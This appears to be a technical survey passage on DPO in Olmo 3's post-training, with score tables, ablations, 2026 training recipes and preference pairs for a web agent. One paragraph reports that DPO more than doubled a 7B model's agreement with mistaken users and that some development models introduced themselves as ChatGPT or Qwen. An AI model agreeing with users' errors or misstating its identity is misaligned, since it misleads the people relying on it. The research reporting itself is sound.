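For Instruct, Ai2 first tried to modernise the Tulu 3 approach with a stronger judge and newer models. This gave no improvement over the preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues think the new models were all so good that the two responses in a pair hardly differed. They then made the rejected responses worse on purpose:

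| Preference data for a 7B Instruct model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

The final Instruct set had about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 delta learning pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations.

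Scores on logic puzzles and chat stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores kept rising for longer, so Ai2 tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. Adding more programming prompts lowered the programming scores.

Delta learning may also depend heavily on the models involved. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried different pairs of generating models. In four sets of runs, the average gain over seven benchmarks was between 0.14 and 0.82 percentage points. In another set, a 1B OLMo 2 model was trained on prompts selected for it, and its average over four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points. These changes are much smaller than the ones in Olmo 3.

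### Scores after each stage

These are the results for the first release of Olmo 3 Think:

| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
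| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO brought most of the improvement in programming and on the 2025 AIME. These gains are much larger than the differences between repeated runs of the tests, which are usually about half a point or less. DPO lowered the IFEval score at both model sizes, but RLVR, which rewarded responses that satisfied testable constraints, raised it above its level before DPO. The drop is consistent with the estimate that only a third of delta learning pairs on such tasks contrast a success with a failure, although other explanations are possible.

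DPO changed the Instruct models much more. The 7B model's MATH score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 and its 2025 AIME score from 7.2 to 20.4. RLVR then raised them to 87.3 and 32.5. Some of the DPO gain probably came from longer answers. Larger models tend to write more, so the chosen responses were often longer than the rejected ones, and extra length helps on mathematics. Ai2 limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. This made answers shorter and lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7B model performed better after RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise model can make better use of a fixed limit on response length.

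The stage scores also miss some changes in behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the 7B model's rate of agreeing with mistaken users more than doubled after DPO, and that the increase persisted through RLVR. Training on delta learning pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on judged pairs alone. Geng and Lambert mention another side effect, that development models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

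### DPO before reinforcement learning

RLVR could in principle make the DPO stage unnecessary. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B Think model by running 1,000 steps of RLVR with and without DPO first:

| Stages | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
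| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 70.0 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when RLVR followed, so the gains from the two stages mostly did not overlap. On IFEval, which RLVR targeted directly, running DPO first made almost no difference to the final score. On GPQA, the model trained with DPO first scored 7.5 points higher after RLVR than the one trained without it.

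The DPO model also had a higher pass@k than the SFT model on the AIME for up to 32 attempts, even though its entropy was lower. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO extended what the model could solve. But the pairs came from a larger model, so the result doesn't show that pairs of the policy's own responses would have the same effect.

The comparison is limited because each row comes from one evaluation run and the version with DPO also learned from an additional 32B teacher. The ablation used only the 7B model and stopped at 1,000 RLVR steps, and longer RLVR might narrow the gap. When Ai2 extended the 32B model's RLVR from 750 to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and was still improving.

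### DPO in the recipes of 2026

Timbers says in the interview that DPO began to disappear from leading training recipes after January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to them. Olmo 3 still used DPO, but most developers of other models made preferences part of the reinforcement learning reward instead. Interconnects outlines the training of six models from 2026: MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1. None of the outlines lists a DPO stage, but they are short and may omit minor stages.

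Several of these models were trained with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer first trains specialist models, for example in mathematics and programming. A general model then writes its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities. Like online DPO, this method trains the model on responses it has just generated, but it gives feedback on every token instead of one preference label for a whole response.

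Lambert explains the decline of DPO by arguing that it helps most when SFT leaves flaws to correct. Olmo 3's SFT used text from other models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek, that differed a lot from Olmo 3's own output. Developers who build SFT data from their own models have fewer flaws to correct. Lambert still expects DPO to be an efficient way for a new team to make progress, and thinks that DPO with verifiable outcomes would work but interests researchers less. Timbers suspects that some of the shift away from DPO is due more to fashion than to careful ablations. Neither view is based on a direct test, and the only relevant ablation in Olmo 3 favours keeping DPO.

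In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell in November 2026, Lambert (2026) still counts preference fine-tuning among the three main methods of post-training, alongside SFT and RLVR. In one figure, he lists DPO, PPO and rejection sampling as ways to learn from responses scored by a reward model or a language model. But his history of recent recipes centres on reinforcement learning and distillation.

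OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for customers who train its models, recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, and reinforcement fine-tuning for complex tasks with measurable results, where the model already has some skill. It advises against DPO for completely new tasks and suggests SFT on some of the preferred responses first. Under this advice, most tasks with a checker would go to reinforcement learning. The guide offers no experiment to support it, and the controlled comparisons on mathematics found online DPO and GRPO about equal.

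The guide also recommends starting with $\beta$ around 1 and describes values near 2 as conservative, though its example uses 0.1. With error-free labels, a high $\beta$ is conservative only if training stops early.

### Pass and fail verdicts for a web agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook with the running title "What Broke & Why", generally advises developers to skip preference tuning when a program can verify the outcome. It makes an exception for an agent that operates a web browser for a user. DPO naturally complements a checker in this case because the agent also has to follow rules while it works.

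A program called a guardrail gives every action a pass or a fail. If the user wants a form's priority set to High and the agent selects Low, the action fails. Verma builds the pairs in three steps:

1. Group the recorded actions by web address, page content and goal.
2. Within each group, separate the actions that passed from those that failed.
3. Pair each passing action with each failing one.

Two attempts that reach the same page and then diverge produce a turn-level preference pair for the decision made there. According to Verma, pairing whole attempts instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, but this figure comes from work on a method called TGPO, not from the handbook's own runs.

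The matching has to be strict. Verma compares a hash of the page, a short code that changes if anything on the page changes, so a clock or an advertisement could prevent a match. The comparison also leaves out the agent's earlier actions. This is harmless only if the policy's input is just the page and the goal, because an agent that remembers its earlier actions could have good reasons to act differently on the same page.

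The guardrail judges each action when the agent takes it, so it can't tell whether an acceptable action leads to success later. *Davinci-Tool* measured this by continuing each branch to the end, while Verma leaves it to a final stage of reinforcement learning. The recorded attempts come from Claude, not the model being trained. Verma is right that DPO can use such data while ordinary GRPO can't, but Playpen shows that pairs from other models can make a policy worse. The handbook sensibly recommends keeping the DPO model only if it passes the guardrail more often than the SFT model.

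### Responses, memory and environment runs

When a checker supplies the reward, DPO's main competitor is GRPO, and the two differ less in cost than DPO and PPO did:

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses generated for each prompt | 2 for delta learning, often 8 or more with a checker | A new group each time | A new group each time |
| Responses used in an update | Usually 2 | Usually 2 | The whole group |
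| Models in the training step | Policy, plus a reference model unless its log-probabilities are stored | Policy and reference model | Policy, plus a reference model if there is a KL penalty |
| New environment runs during training | None | Throughout | Throughout |

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using groups of 16 responses for GRPO on a 32B model. Olmo 3's version of GRPO dropped the KL penalty, so it needed no reference model. Its training step could keep fewer models in memory than a DPO step with a reference model loaded, although it still had to process more responses.

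Generating text takes far more compute than updating the weights. During RLVR, Olmo 3 Think generated responses averaging more than 10,000 tokens. In one typical run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which the weight update took 125. Ai2 used 20 machines to generate responses for the 32B model and 8 to train it. For the 7B model, RLVR took about 15 days at first and 6 days after Ai2 improved its software. Offline DPO generates its responses once, and a developer can then reuse them to try other learning rates or values of $\beta$.

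Environments with many steps make this difference larger. Lambert's talk includes median times from a production run at Microsoft AI:

| Task | Time per attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

At the median, a group of eight software engineering attempts takes more than 12 hours of environment time, though the attempts can run in parallel. Online DPO and GRPO both need these runs. For a web agent, the runs also need a sandbox, because an exploring policy could submit or delete real data thousands of times. DPO on recorded attempts avoids both the environment time and the need for a sandbox.

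It can lose this advantage if labeling requires new runs. Estimating which of two actions is better by sampling 64 continuations of each takes 128 runs for one turn-level pair. If each run lasted 93 minutes, the pair would take almost 200 hours of environment time. A guardrail that checks the action immediately needs no continuations, but it covers only the rules that someone has written down.
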